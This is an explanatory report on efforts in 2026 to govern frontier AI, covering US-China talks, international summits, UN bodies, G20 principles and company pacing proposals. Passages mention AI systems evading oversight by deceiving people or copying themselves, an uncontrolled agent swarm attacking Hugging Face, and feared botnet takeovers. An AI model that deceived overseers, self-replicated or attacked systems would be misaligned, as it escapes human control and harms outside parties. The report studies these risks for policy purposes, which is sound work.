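This distinction matters for Ro Khanna, a Democratic representative whose California district covers part of Silicon Valley, because he has called for inspections, which are meant to make trust unnecessary. Both countries would have to accept them, so inspectors acceptable to Beijing would need access to American data centres. The companies would worry about their model weights and training methods, and senators who objected to two Chinese scientists appearing by video link would object far more to Chinese inspectors entering the data centres. Neutral inspectors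 would reduce these concerns, but verification would still be technically difficult.

The Alliance for Secure AI wants a deal that is both "verifiable" and "enforceable". Inspectors can discover a violation, but enforcement requires someone to punish it, and no court can compel either country. The United States could cut off chips, and China could cut off critical minerals. Each could also resume its own development, which is probably the most believable threat because it needs nobody else's help. But that threat would deter the other government only if its fear of a race were stronger than its desire to win.

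Another objection is that talks give China influence over American policy. In a related April editorial, The Washington Post called Sanders's hopes for cooperation a dangerous fantasy, according to Pekingnology. Beijing has an interest in using the relationship this way. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told The Straits Times that China needed to stop the "spiral of additional export controls" and should negotiate with the friendlier members of Trump's team.

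The evidence from November mostly suggests that the talks had not softened the American position. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips and servers. Mint reports that the Treasury, Bessent's department, wrote the rule with the National Security Council. But Trump told Fox News that Nvidia might sell its more powerful Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced.

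Bessent also argues that the American lead is itself a protection, because American companies need better models to defend against "dangerous" Chinese ones that people already use in cyberattacks. This argument is persuasive about misuse, since a stronger system can find and fix security flaws before a weaker one exploits them, but it doesn't hold if the country that is ahead loses control of its own system.

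### How long a lead would last

Supporters of an agreement answer that a narrow lead leaves little time to make AI safe. Epoch AI has estimated that since 2023 the best Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by about seven months on average. If China advances as fast as the United States has, the United States could stop alone for at most seven months before China catches up.

The table shows what happens to that lead under different arrangements. It measures progress in months of work at full speed.

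| American speed | Chinese speed | Time until China draws level |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Full | Never |
| Stopped | Full | 7 months |
| Half | Half | Never |
| Half | Full, by cheating | 14 months |

In the last case, China would gain half a month on the United States every month. If inspectors discovered the cheating after three months, the American lead would have shrunk from 7 months to 5.5, and the United States could return to full speed while still ahead. The inspections would not have to be perfect or immediate, as long as they detected cheating within a few months.

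If both countries developed AI at half speed, China would take 14 months instead of seven to reach America's present level. An agreement to slow down could therefore give the United States more time to work on safety without losing its lead. That should appeal to people who want the United States to stay ahead, but it is also why China might want something in return, such as chips or access to safety research.

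The calculation assumes that the follower progresses as fast as the leader. A follower can sometimes go faster by copying published methods or stealing unpublished ones, but a shortage of chips may slow it down.

### What evidence could settle

Independent testers can partly measure the American lead by giving American and Chinese models the same new problems and recording how many months pass before a Chinese model matches an American score. They need to keep the problems secret because developers can train for published tests. They also can't test models that companies or governments have not released. Trump's claim that the United States leads "by a lot" and the seven-month estimate could both be right if he was thinking of chips or investment, but only the lead in models would show how long American companies could wait without falling behind.

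Bessent said China was "probably many years behind" in chips. He noted that China had ordered few of Nvidia's H200s, the best chip it can buy under licence, and attributed this to China's effort to build its own. The low orders could mean that Chinese chips are already good enough for many purposes, or that Beijing is accepting slower progress now to avoid depending on a supplier that Washington controls.

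Production figures would help decide between these explanations. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, estimated in December 2025 that the AI chips Huawei made that year would supply about 5% as much computing power as Nvidia's, and that the figure would fall to about 2% in 2027. If he is right, China still depends heavily on foreign chips for large-scale training, whether it buys, rents or smuggles them. Inspectors could then trace much of its computing power through foreign suppliers, and a threat to cut off the supply would put pressure on China.

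The United States' advantage in chips gives it leverage over China, but that leverage may not last. Every new restriction gives China another reason to develop its own chips. Selling it more chips would prolong its dependence but narrow the American lead. The United States could offer some access in exchange for inspections while China still needs American chips.

Better figures on models and chips would not show whether Chinese leaders believe they could lose control of the AI they build. McGuire thinks cooperation is harder because China is close enough to the United States to believe it can catch up. McGuire also thinks September's modest results may be near the most that relations between the two countries allow. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University suggested that they start by discussing how each country sees the risks and what it can do at home to reduce them.

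## The United Nations and the AI summits

Most countries are not part of the talks between Washington and Beijing, although an AI system that escaped control in either country could harm them too. Their governments have discussed that danger at four international AI summits since 2023 and at the United Nations. At the first summit, they warned of catastrophic harm. Later summits drew more signatories but focused more on access and economic benefits. Warnings about losing control of AI became prominent again in late 2026, mainly in appeals that only some governments signed.

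### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Britain hosted the first summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. In the UK Government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the signatories acknowledged that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", deliberately or not, and named "unintended issues of control" as one source of danger. According to James and Suleiman's *28 countries and the EU sign the "Bletchley Declaration" on AI* (2023), the signatories were the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China. Silicon UK's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) described this as agreement that AI poses a potentially catastrophic risk "to humanity", which is a stronger claim than the declaration makes.

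In Seoul in May 2024, ministers from 27 countries and the European Union, but not China, signed a statement that described loss of control more precisely. They warned of severe risks from AI systems that might evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying themselves without permission.

At France's AI Action Summit in February 2025, about 60 countries, including China, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. They praised the earlier summits' work on safety and listed safety among their aims, but did not mention catastrophic harm or loss of control.

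The New Delhi summit of February 2026 was the first in the Global South (Nolan, *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, 2026). Its declaration called secure and trustworthy AI "foundational to building trust and maximizing societal and economic benefits" (quoted in Daily Sabah, *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps*, 2026). This passage presents safety as a way to get people to use AI, whereas governments at Bletchley had wanted it to prevent a disaster.

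| Summit | On severe harm and control | Signatories | US, UK and China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | Possible catastrophic harm; "issues of control" | 28 countries and the EU | All signed |
| Seoul, 2024 (ministers' statement) | Severe risks, including systems that evade oversight | 27 countries and the EU | US and UK signed |
| Paris, 2025 | Neither mentioned | About 60 countries | China signed |
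| New Delhi, 2026 | "Secure, trustworthy and robust AI" | 86 countries and two organisations at first; later 91 in all | All signed |

None of the four texts binds anyone. The closest thing to a rule for stopping is a promise made in Seoul by 16 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer now called Z.ai. Each company would set its own thresholds for intolerable risk and would not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below them. Meta's 2025 policy, which Sanders quoted when he asked the company to pause, followed from that promise.

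### Why the United States and Britain did not sign in Paris

The two governments refused for nearly opposite reasons. Britain said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. Some campaigners suspected the British government of wanting to please Donald Trump, which it denied. The American vice-president, JD Vance, told the summit that the AI future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety" and warned against excessive regulation.

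The United States and Britain both signed the New Delhi Declaration, according to ThePrint's *AI Summit ends with 88 nations adopting New Delhi Declaration* (2026). The American position had hardly changed. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, told the summit that the United States rejected global governance of AI. He could still accept a declaration that offered only voluntary initiatives and, as Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) notes, emphasised respect for national sovereignty. Britain's signature is harder to reconcile with its complaint in Paris, because the New Delhi text contained no concrete commitments either.

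### The scientific panel and the Global Dialogue

The UN General Assembly created two permanent bodies for AI in August 2025. One of them, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, has 40 experts, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer. Yoshua Bengio chairs it with Maria Ressa, a Philippine journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. In February 2026 the General Assembly approved the members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against.

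The panel's job is to summarise the evidence every year. It is not allowed to study military AI or tell governments which policies to adopt, and it cannot make a company hand over a model for testing.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first findings, the *Preliminary Report*, on 1 July 2026, four months after its first meeting. The report's central warning is that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. The panel also describes a dilemma for governments, which need evidence to act but may be too late if they wait until the evidence is clear. This is a reason to act early, but it doesn't establish how much a government should be willing to give up to do so.

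Bengio put the danger more strongly in the press release, which Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) quotes. He said science "currently cannot guarantee" that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm, "either on its own or due to malicious users". The first possibility is loss of control. His statement is weaker than a forecast, because scientists cannot guarantee the safety of many everyday technologies. It matters most to people who think developers should have to prove a system is safe before building it.

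Bengio also leads the *International AI Safety Report*, which covers much of the same evidence. The panel's advantage over the report is political. The General Assembly appointed its members, so the governments that voted for them will find it harder to dismiss the findings as the work of a few rich countries.

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is an annual meeting at which governments, companies and other groups discuss AI. Its co-chairs summarise the discussion, but the meeting cannot make rules, and it too leaves out military uses. Secretary-General António Guterres said that 111 of the countries at the first Dialogue, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, had never before taken part in a debate on AI, according to the Berliner Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit“*. Their attendance greatly widened participation, but it did not amount to an agreement about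 risk. The panel plans to have its next annual report ready for the second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027.

### Altman and Amodei at the Security Council

The Security Council, unlike the panel and the Dialogue, can impose legal obligations on every UN member, but any of its five permanent members can veto a resolution. The Council first met to discuss the risks of AI in 2023, when China's representative said the technology should not become a "runaway horse", according to The Times of Israel's *AI chiefs warn UN Security Council of security risks*.

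On 23 September 2026 it heard from the heads of three AI companies. Dario Amodei told members that badly managed AI could be "a risk to humanity as a whole". dpa-AFX's *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* (2026) lists three suggestions from him:

- narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons
- evaluation systems that keep up with AI development
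- common global standards for testing models for misuse and loss of control.

He also asked for international reporting of serious incidents, Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) adds.

The weapons ban would be the easiest to agree on, partly because much of it is already law. A 1972 convention forbids its members to make biological weapons by any method, and in 2004 the Security Council required all countries to ban non-state groups from making them. A new agreement would add the most if it required developers to check whether their models help with such weapons. A ban would do little about loss of control of AI, which only the testing standards address directly.

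Sam Altman made a less specific call for international cooperation. He said "labs in San Francisco alone" could not make the most important decisions, and that governments accountable to their people should shape them. He also said the industry must not accept too much risk just because the benefits are great.

Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, drew a different lesson from the attack on his company. He wanted stronger standards for monitoring and disclosing incidents, but he considered unequal access to powerful AI a bigger risk than the AI itself and argued that "fear-based narratives" lead to bad decisions. Hugging Face had used AI to defend itself, which supports his case for giving defenders access to good models, but an attacker stronger than any available defence would be harder to stop.

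Bengio, who also spoke, told members not to accept the companies' claim that they are trapped in a race. He said the race "is the product of choices", according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control*. Each company does choose to race, though one that stops alone may lose ground.

Four of the permanent members replied as follows, according to Hürriyet Daily News:

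- **United States:** Kratsios opposed a global regulator. He wanted each government to build its own expertise and to cooperate by sharing best practices.
- **China:** Ambassador Fu Cong called for stronger regulatory frameworks, emergency response mechanisms and cooperation across borders.
- **France:** Foreign Minister Jean-Noël Barrot, who chaired the meeting, wanted an international framework to regulate AI.
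- **United Kingdom:** Foreign Secretary Ed Miliband said governments could not leave public protection to technology companies, and promised to put AI at the centre of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027.

Press accounts do not report Russia's position or any resolution or joint statement from the meeting. The American reply makes a strong resolution unlikely, especially since Trump had told the General Assembly the day before that he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Yet the White House announced its AI incident channel with China that same week. It agreed with its main rival on warnings about incidents, one of Amodei's requests, so its objection appears to be largely to global institutions.

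### The G20's Carolina Principles

G20 technology ministers had met three weeks earlier in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, while the United States held the group's presidency. On 2 September they endorsed *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026), which do not mention catastrophic harm or loss of control. The principles also do not refer to artificial intelligence by name, although the Trump administration promoted them as a framework for AI policy.

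The ministers advise governments to rely on existing rules for each sector and to limit new regulation to "novel considerations" that current law cannot adequately address. A government could argue that an AI system acting against its developer's instructions is one such consideration. But the ministers also ask governments to take into account the "opportunity cost of delayed or forgone adoption", and they mention risk only in general terms.

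Press coverage made the principles sound stricter than they are. Eastland wrote in *US secures G20 support for light-touch rules on AI, emerging tech* that the principles call on countries to avoid creating new AI regulators. Mint's *AI rules vs innovation* had reported before the meeting that American officials would push for this. The published principles contain no such clause, so a country that endorsed them could still set up a department like the one Sanders wants.

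In an accompanying statement that does discuss AI, the G20 (2026) ministers acknowledged the group's earlier AI principles and affirmed that consumers would choose among models "through free market competition". Competition can hurt a company whose product fails its own customers, but it gives less protection to outsiders such as Hugging Face.

Some speakers in Chapel Hill did raise the danger. Henna Virkkunen of the European Commission cited recent attacks by uncontrolled models and called for close international coordination, according to InfoCom's *Συναίνεση του G20 σε αμερικανικό πλαίσιο για πιο ευέλικτους κανόνες ΤΝ* (2026). Altman and Demis Hassabis said international standards and oversight were needed. Jensen Huang of Nvidia disagreed, telling governments to regulate "actual harm" and not "theoretical and hypothetical harm". On that view, a government could regulate in response to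 break-ins, which have already happened, but could not regulate to prevent a disaster until one had occurred.

All G20 members, including China and Russia, backed the non-binding principles. As of early December the group's leaders had not adopted them, but they are due to consider them in Florida on 14 and 15 December. G20 foreign ministers failed to agree on any joint text in October, mainly because of the wars between some of the participating countries, according to The Rio Times' *G20 Heads to Miami Without a Consensus*.

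### Bridgetown and the smaller appeals

The United Nations and Barbados held another summit, solely on AI safety, in Bridgetown on 23 November. Guterres cited AI developers' warnings about potential existential risks (WAM, *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards*, 2026). He asked governments to develop within a year a common framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, evaluation of powerful models and greater openness about serious incidents and near misses (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026).

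Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, described the proposed framework as a structure that countries could use to build their own safety institutions. It would not be a treaty or a regulation. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so he will not be there to negotiate it.

Two appeals from smaller groups of governments preceded the summit. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, issued a "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", which the summit took up, according to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety*. By November, 32 countries and the European Commission had signed it, Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados* reports. French President Emmanuel Macron's Paris Call for AI Security had the support of 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders. Macron wants to make access to markets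 conditional on accepting its principles, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. So far this is only his suggestion, but the European Union's market is large enough that adopting it could influence American companies without Washington's consent.

Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said that her government should be able to shut down any AI it buys, as a condition of purchase, and that a laboratory should pay if its agent hacks a Barbadian bank. The first demand would help with products that Barbados uses, but not with an agent that attacks it from abroad. The second covers that case, but only if a court can make a foreign company pay.

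The Berliner Zeitung found no evidence of American or Chinese pledges in Bridgetown.

### Do broad forums weaken safety?

Critics of large forums argue that most members care more about getting access to AI than about restraining it. Much of the Bridgetown summit fits that description. Participants asked for investment in poorer countries and for shared regional pools of AI chips, and Guterres sought about $3 billion for a fund to build AI skills and capacity. Critics also complain that large forums are slow. The Stimson Center, writing about a Security Council debate in 2025, observed that many UN procedures date from the era of telegrams.

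In a forum that works by consensus, any member can remove a sentence. Suppose, for illustration, that each government has an independent 2% chance of rejecting any mention of loss of control. A sentence mentioning it would have a 56% chance (0.98^29) of staying in the text with Bletchley's 29 signatories, but only a 17% chance (0.98^88) with the first 88 in New Delhi.

The record does not fit this explanation very well, because real governments have unequal influence. The G20 has only 21 members, which would give a sentence on loss of control a 65% chance of being included, yet its ministers left the subject out. Their host had drafted the principles and wanted light regulation. The change of American government between Seoul and Paris probably weakened the texts more than the growing number of signatories did. China also had doubts about safety language. Days before China endorsed the Carolina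 Principles, an account linked to its state broadcaster accused the United States of using "safety boundaries" to assert control over the technology.

Poorer countries have their own reasons to worry about safety. Gill cited World Bank figures showing that high-income countries have 500 teams for responding to computer security incidents, while low-income countries have six. An escaped AI agent could therefore do more damage in the countries with the least say over how companies build it. Access and control can also be compatible. A shared regional pool of chips would be easier for inspectors to monitor than the same chips scattered among many owners, and MIRI's draft treaty would let people use monitored chips remotely.

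The argument for broad forums is that a smaller agreement would eventually need everyone else's help. If the United States and China limited training, other countries could still host data centres or let smugglers resell chips. Governments that had helped establish the facts, and that could still use AI for their hospitals and schools, would have more reason to cooperate. The Montreal Protocol, which every country eventually joined, began in 1987 with 24 countries and the European Community. It restricted trade with countries that stayed out, but gave poorer members extra time to comply and, later, money.

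A common factual basis could also make an agreement easier to reach. Tony Oweke negotiated on AI at the United Nations for a bloc of 134 developing countries. In *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2026), he argues that scientific bodies on climate and biodiversity have helped to spur collective action when they balanced credibility with political legitimacy. China might trust the UN panel's evidence on loss of control more than the same evidence from an American company. However, the United States voted against the panel's membership, so the government whose companies lead the field may give the findings the least weight.

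The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) reports that Britain now hopes to form a "coalition of the willing" on regulation during its G20 presidency, and that Andy Burnham has promised to outline his ideas in Florida. Such a group could agree on stronger language than the full G20. But unless the United States or China joined, it would have to influence most frontier developers from outside, through market access or the supply of chipmaking equipment.

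## What the AI companies propose

Several heads of AI companies agree with Sanders that people could lose control of advanced AI. They intend to keep building it, though some want to do so more slowly or under shared rules. They disagree about whether companies or governments should set those rules.

### If the others slow down too

Early in 2026, Demis Hassabis said he would support a pause if he knew other companies and countries would join, and Dario Amodei favoured trying to slow down if other countries did. Both statements fit case B in the earlier example of two rivals, but neither commits a company to anything until it can check what its competitors are doing.

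Amodei was wary of anything more drastic at the time. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he complained that some of the loudest voices of 2023 and 2024 had "called for extreme actions without having the evidence that would justify them". But he also thought AI might be only one or two years from building its own next generation (passage reproduced in Lockwood, *From The Adolescence of Technology by Dario Amodei*).

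In July, employees of the leading companies published a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. A copy of the signatory list (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*) shows 1,134 signatories on 28 July, 267 of them anonymous. Their main complaint, as quoted by The AI Daily Brief, was that "the world lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace". The letter wanted those tools available in case they were needed, so an employee who thought it too early to slow down could still sign. The AI Daily Brief objected that any such scheme requires somebody to decide who gets access to powerful AI, and that its supporters had not explained why the people deciding would be wiser than anyone else.

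Jacob Coxon went further than the letter. In September he resigned from Anthropic and accused both it and OpenAI, where he had previously worked, of racing towards a self-improving superintelligence, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace* reports that Amodei published his first essay on pacing days after warnings from inside his company that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

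### Amodei's three steps

In that essay, dated 12 September, Amodei wrote that he had changed his mind about speed because AI had been accelerating its own development since about the summer, and because of the attack on Hugging Face. He worried that within six to twelve months, a more capable swarm of agents that behaved as badly could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

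He proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take in order:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the difficulty of checking compliance.

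Anthropic committed itself only to the first step. Amodei borrowed the idea of embedded evaluators from banking, where supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee, and he considers it the key to verifying any promise to slow down. An embedded evaluator could notice a secret training run that an auditor of finished models would miss. The second step needs government help because competition law makes some forms of coordination between rivals difficult. It generally forbids companies from agreeing to limit what they produce, even for a good reason.

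Amodei hoped to gain "an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of capability. He would use the time to run companies more carefully, improve alignment, test models for longer, and study what happens inside them, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

### Five principles for a law

Amodei was already calling for more than voluntary steps by June, when Anthropic published a framework for federal regulation. The framework called for compulsory outside tests and a government agency that could block or withdraw dangerous models, as aviation regulators can ground aircraft. Before then, the company had mostly supported transparency laws, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

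His essay of 30 November extends those powers to earlier stages of development. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* and Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) set out its five principles:

1. **Risk assessments.** Companies would assess a frontier model when they begin to train it and when they begin to use it internally, as well as before release. They would also disclose serious incidents.
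2. **Testing and audits.** Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. The authorities could block a model's training, internal use or release.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company would have to accept them.
4. **A speed limit on self-improvement.** A company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors. A qualified agency could extend the wait.
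5. **Safety that keeps up with capability.** The authorities could stop the training or deployment of a model that passed a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety.

Unlike Hawley and Blumenthal's bill or Trump's June order, such a law would apply to internal evaluations like the one that led to the attack on Hugging Face.

Federal law would set a minimum that states could exceed in most areas. Companies would be liable for harm caused by their carelessness even if they had followed every rule. Amodei also wants tighter chip controls on China, including limits on its remote use of data centres abroad.

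Amodei does not say where the capability thresholds should lie and would leave that to an agency such as CAISSI, the US government's AI testing centre. Agencies commonly fill in such details, but the choice of thresholds will decide whether the law stops anything. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz supports most of the principles but suspects that risk assessments would be easy to game. He points out that Anthropic wrote one safety document to comply with California's law while keeping its own separate policy.

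### Why Amodei rejects a pause

Amodei gives three reasons for calling a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He says that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", cites AI's great benefits, and believes that people can build it safely. He adds that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop".

Only the first reason depends on other countries. If China agreed to stop and inspectors could confirm it, a pause would still delay the benefits, and Amodei would presumably still believe that careful companies don't need one. Mowshowitz therefore wants him to say outright whether he would support an indefinite pause that included everyone. Amodei's conditional statement early in the year suggested that he might at least slow down, but the reasons he gave in November suggest that he would not stop.

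Anthropic has described a future in which Washington fails to close gaps in its chip controls, so Chinese companies overtake American ones and authoritarian governments shape the rules for AI. But AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that slower American progress would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to copy by distillation (training a model on another model's answers) and fewer good ideas to steal. How much this would slow them depends on how heavily they rely on copying.

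The essay offers a general argument that AI can be built safely. Amodei writes that the risks depend on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can examine its internal workings, and whether they withhold it when something looks wrong. Mowshowitz accepts that careful work solves most of the problems with today's systems, but he says the essay doesn't explain why it should be enough for systems more capable than their makers. Amodei and Stuart Russell disagree on the same point, and the November essay doesn't settle it.

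### What Anthropic did first

Anthropic delayed the start of pretraining for its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay and that he would extend it if security and alignment had not improved enough by January. Smaller research projects continued. The company also paused general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

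Dozens of technical staff moved to safety and security work, and more than 100 others were due to follow. Anthropic found and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its systems and began using tightly restricted computers for its most sensitive models to make their weights harder to steal.

It also adopted a 14-day version of the proposed waiting period. For two weeks after training a model that advances the frontier, its researchers may use the model for safety and security work but not to make future models more capable. Amodei calls these measures experiments and admits the wait is much shorter than the one he wants in law.

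A six-week delay would use up nearly half of a three-month lead over rivals, but it is small compared with the acceleration in Anthropic's own work. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, reviewed the company's internal data and interviewed its staff. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in 2025, largely with the help of AI, KTVU reports. At that speed, a company that lost six weeks out of a year would still make 1.77 times the previous year's progress (2 × 46/52).

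### One model under three rules

The table shows what would happen to Anthropic's next model under different rules. The assumptions are that training starts in mid-January 2027 and takes four months, and that a pause begins on 1 January and lasts exactly a year. The length of training and the pause are invented for illustration.

| Rule | Training starts | Training ends | The model may help build its successor |
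|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | Mid-January 2027 | Mid-May 2027 | Mid-May 2027 |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Mid-January 2027 | Mid-May 2027 | End of May 2027 |
| 60-day wait | Mid-January 2027 | Mid-May 2027 | Mid-July 2027 |
| Conditional pause, lifted after a year | Mid-January 2028 | Mid-May 2028 | Mid-May 2028 |
| Permanent ban on superintelligence, if the model is below the legal definition | Mid-January 2027 | Mid-May 2027 | Mid-May 2027 |
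| Permanent ban on superintelligence, if it is above the definition | Never | Never | Never |

A pause delays both the next model and the one after it, while a waiting period delays only the second. If nobody met the conditions for lifting the pause, its row would look like the last row. The ban restricts superintelligence more than either does but has no effect on weaker models, which is why Sanders and Casar's bill combines it with a pause. Their bill also treats recursive self-improvement as a forbidden warning sign, so a model might never be allowed to build its successor.

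Häggström calculates that if six more generations of Claude, Anthropic's model, would bring AI beyond human control, waiting 14 days each time would give humanity 84 more days. Waiting 60 days each time would give 360, and waiting 90 would give 540. He assumes for the sake of argument that no progress happens during the waits, which is generous to Amodei because people and older models could continue the work.

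Suppose the new model would let researchers work *s* times as fast as the old one. In a wait of *W* days, they could still do with the old model what the new one would have helped them do in *W*/*s* days. The real delay is therefore

*W* × (1 − 1/*s*).

A 60-day wait sets them back 20 days if the new model makes them 1.5 times as fast, and 48 days if it makes them five times as fast. The rule has the most effect when each new model is a large advance on the last, which is also when people most need time to examine the new one.

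The 60-day wait would also slow a runaway loop more than it would slow ordinary progress. In the example based on Chan and colleagues' estimates, software quality doubles nine times in 17 months, and the last doubling takes about two weeks. If each doubling required a new model and nobody made progress during the waits, the rule would stretch the last doubling to two and a half months and the whole sequence to nearly three years. Amodei makes this point by comparing the rule to a nuclear reactor's control rods, which keep a chain reaction from speeding up.

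A company could try to avoid the wait by training a series of models, each too small an improvement on the last to count as "significantly greater". To prevent this, the agency would have to compare every new model with the last one that completed the wait. Safety research is another possible loophole, because a better method for making a model follow instructions may also make it more useful.

If American companies were the only ones to obey the rule, repeated waits could use up their lead over China. Epoch AI estimates that lead at seven months, and four waits that each delayed the companies by the full 60 days would add up to about eight months.

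### OpenAI's rising limit

OpenAI announced its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, a few hours after Amodei's second essay. In it, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman write that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were far beyond human understanding. They therefore want "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", and they want developers to prove that their safeguards are sufficient before passing each capability threshold.

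These limits could rise as safety methods improved and people became more capable, whereas a permanent ban by Congress would stay fixed. Altman said society would have to decide how much smarter than people AI should become, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). He and Brockman also wrote that OpenAI "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future. Supporters of a ban could accept that statement but would disagree that a company should judge when control is secure.

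The proposal builds on an essay of 22 November by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who wanted shared measures of AI progress to guide decisions about going further, People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports. The main measure would be perplexity, alongside other tests. It shows how well a language model predicts the next token of a text. If the model gives the *n* tokens that actually come next the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, its perplexity is

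(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*).

A model that gives three successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing each time among four equally likely options. Lower perplexity is better. Researchers can measure perplexity at any point in training, so they could use it to detect early that a model was nearing a threshold.

Pachocki acknowledges that the figures are hard to compare between companies, partly because companies divide text into different tokens. If another model predicted the same text equally well but used tokens twice as long, its perplexity would be 16 instead of 4. Companies could correct for this by measuring per character on an agreed text. He also concedes that perplexity misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*.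 This weakness is harder to fix, and it would let a company stay within a perplexity limit while making its system much more capable after pretraining.

Perplexity also cannot measure how far an AI system exceeds human abilities, which is what OpenAI wants to limit. Language models have been better than people at predicting the next token for years, even when they failed at simple tasks.

The first threshold would concern monitorability, or whether people can follow what a model is doing. OpenAI says its models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable. Diario TI notes that Altman and Brockman do not say where the first threshold should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. They also give government no specific role.

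OpenAI used to be more definite about enforcement. Its *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) suggested capping the yearly growth in frontier capability and creating an international authority, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that could inspect systems and require audits. The 2026 statement includes a more specific measure of progress but no organization to enforce the limit.

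### Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI

The September essay quickly drew support. Altman wrote that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to admit independent evaluators too, according to Financial Express' *We must slow the pace* (2026). Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Hassabis also expressed support.

Google has not visibly slowed down since. Logan Kilpatrick, who works on its AI products, said in September that the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement. It then released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. This is consistent with Hassabis's offer early in the year to pause only if everyone else did.

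Elon Musk, who runs xAI, replied that "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that he did not endorse any particular policy and that xAI had raised $20 billion to build its systems faster. Musk signed the pause letter in March 2023 and founded xAI the same year.

Meta has been less supportive of the idea. Mark Zuckerberg implied in September that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, citing Meta's delay of one of its Muse models over safety concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). His AI chief, Alexandr Wang, has publicly worried about society handing itself over to AI. Both positions are consistent with a belief that each company can decide for itself when to delay a model.

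Michael Parekh reports in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (2026) that Nvidia's Jensen Huang disagreed with Amodei's call. This is consistent with Huang's advice to G20 ministers to regulate actual harm rather than hypothetical harm. Nvidia has a direct financial interest in the outcome because it sells chips to most of the companies that would have to slow down. That interest does not make Huang wrong, but it deserves the same scrutiny as Anthropic's interest in rules.

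### Are the warnings good for business?

Some people have suspected since 2023 that such warnings are marketing. Quartz wrote that Amodei's January essay read like "a positioning statement", and Alberto reports that some readers saw the September one as a ploy ahead of Anthropic's stock market listing. The company listed on 19 November, raising a record $81 billion, and published its second essay on pacing eleven days later.

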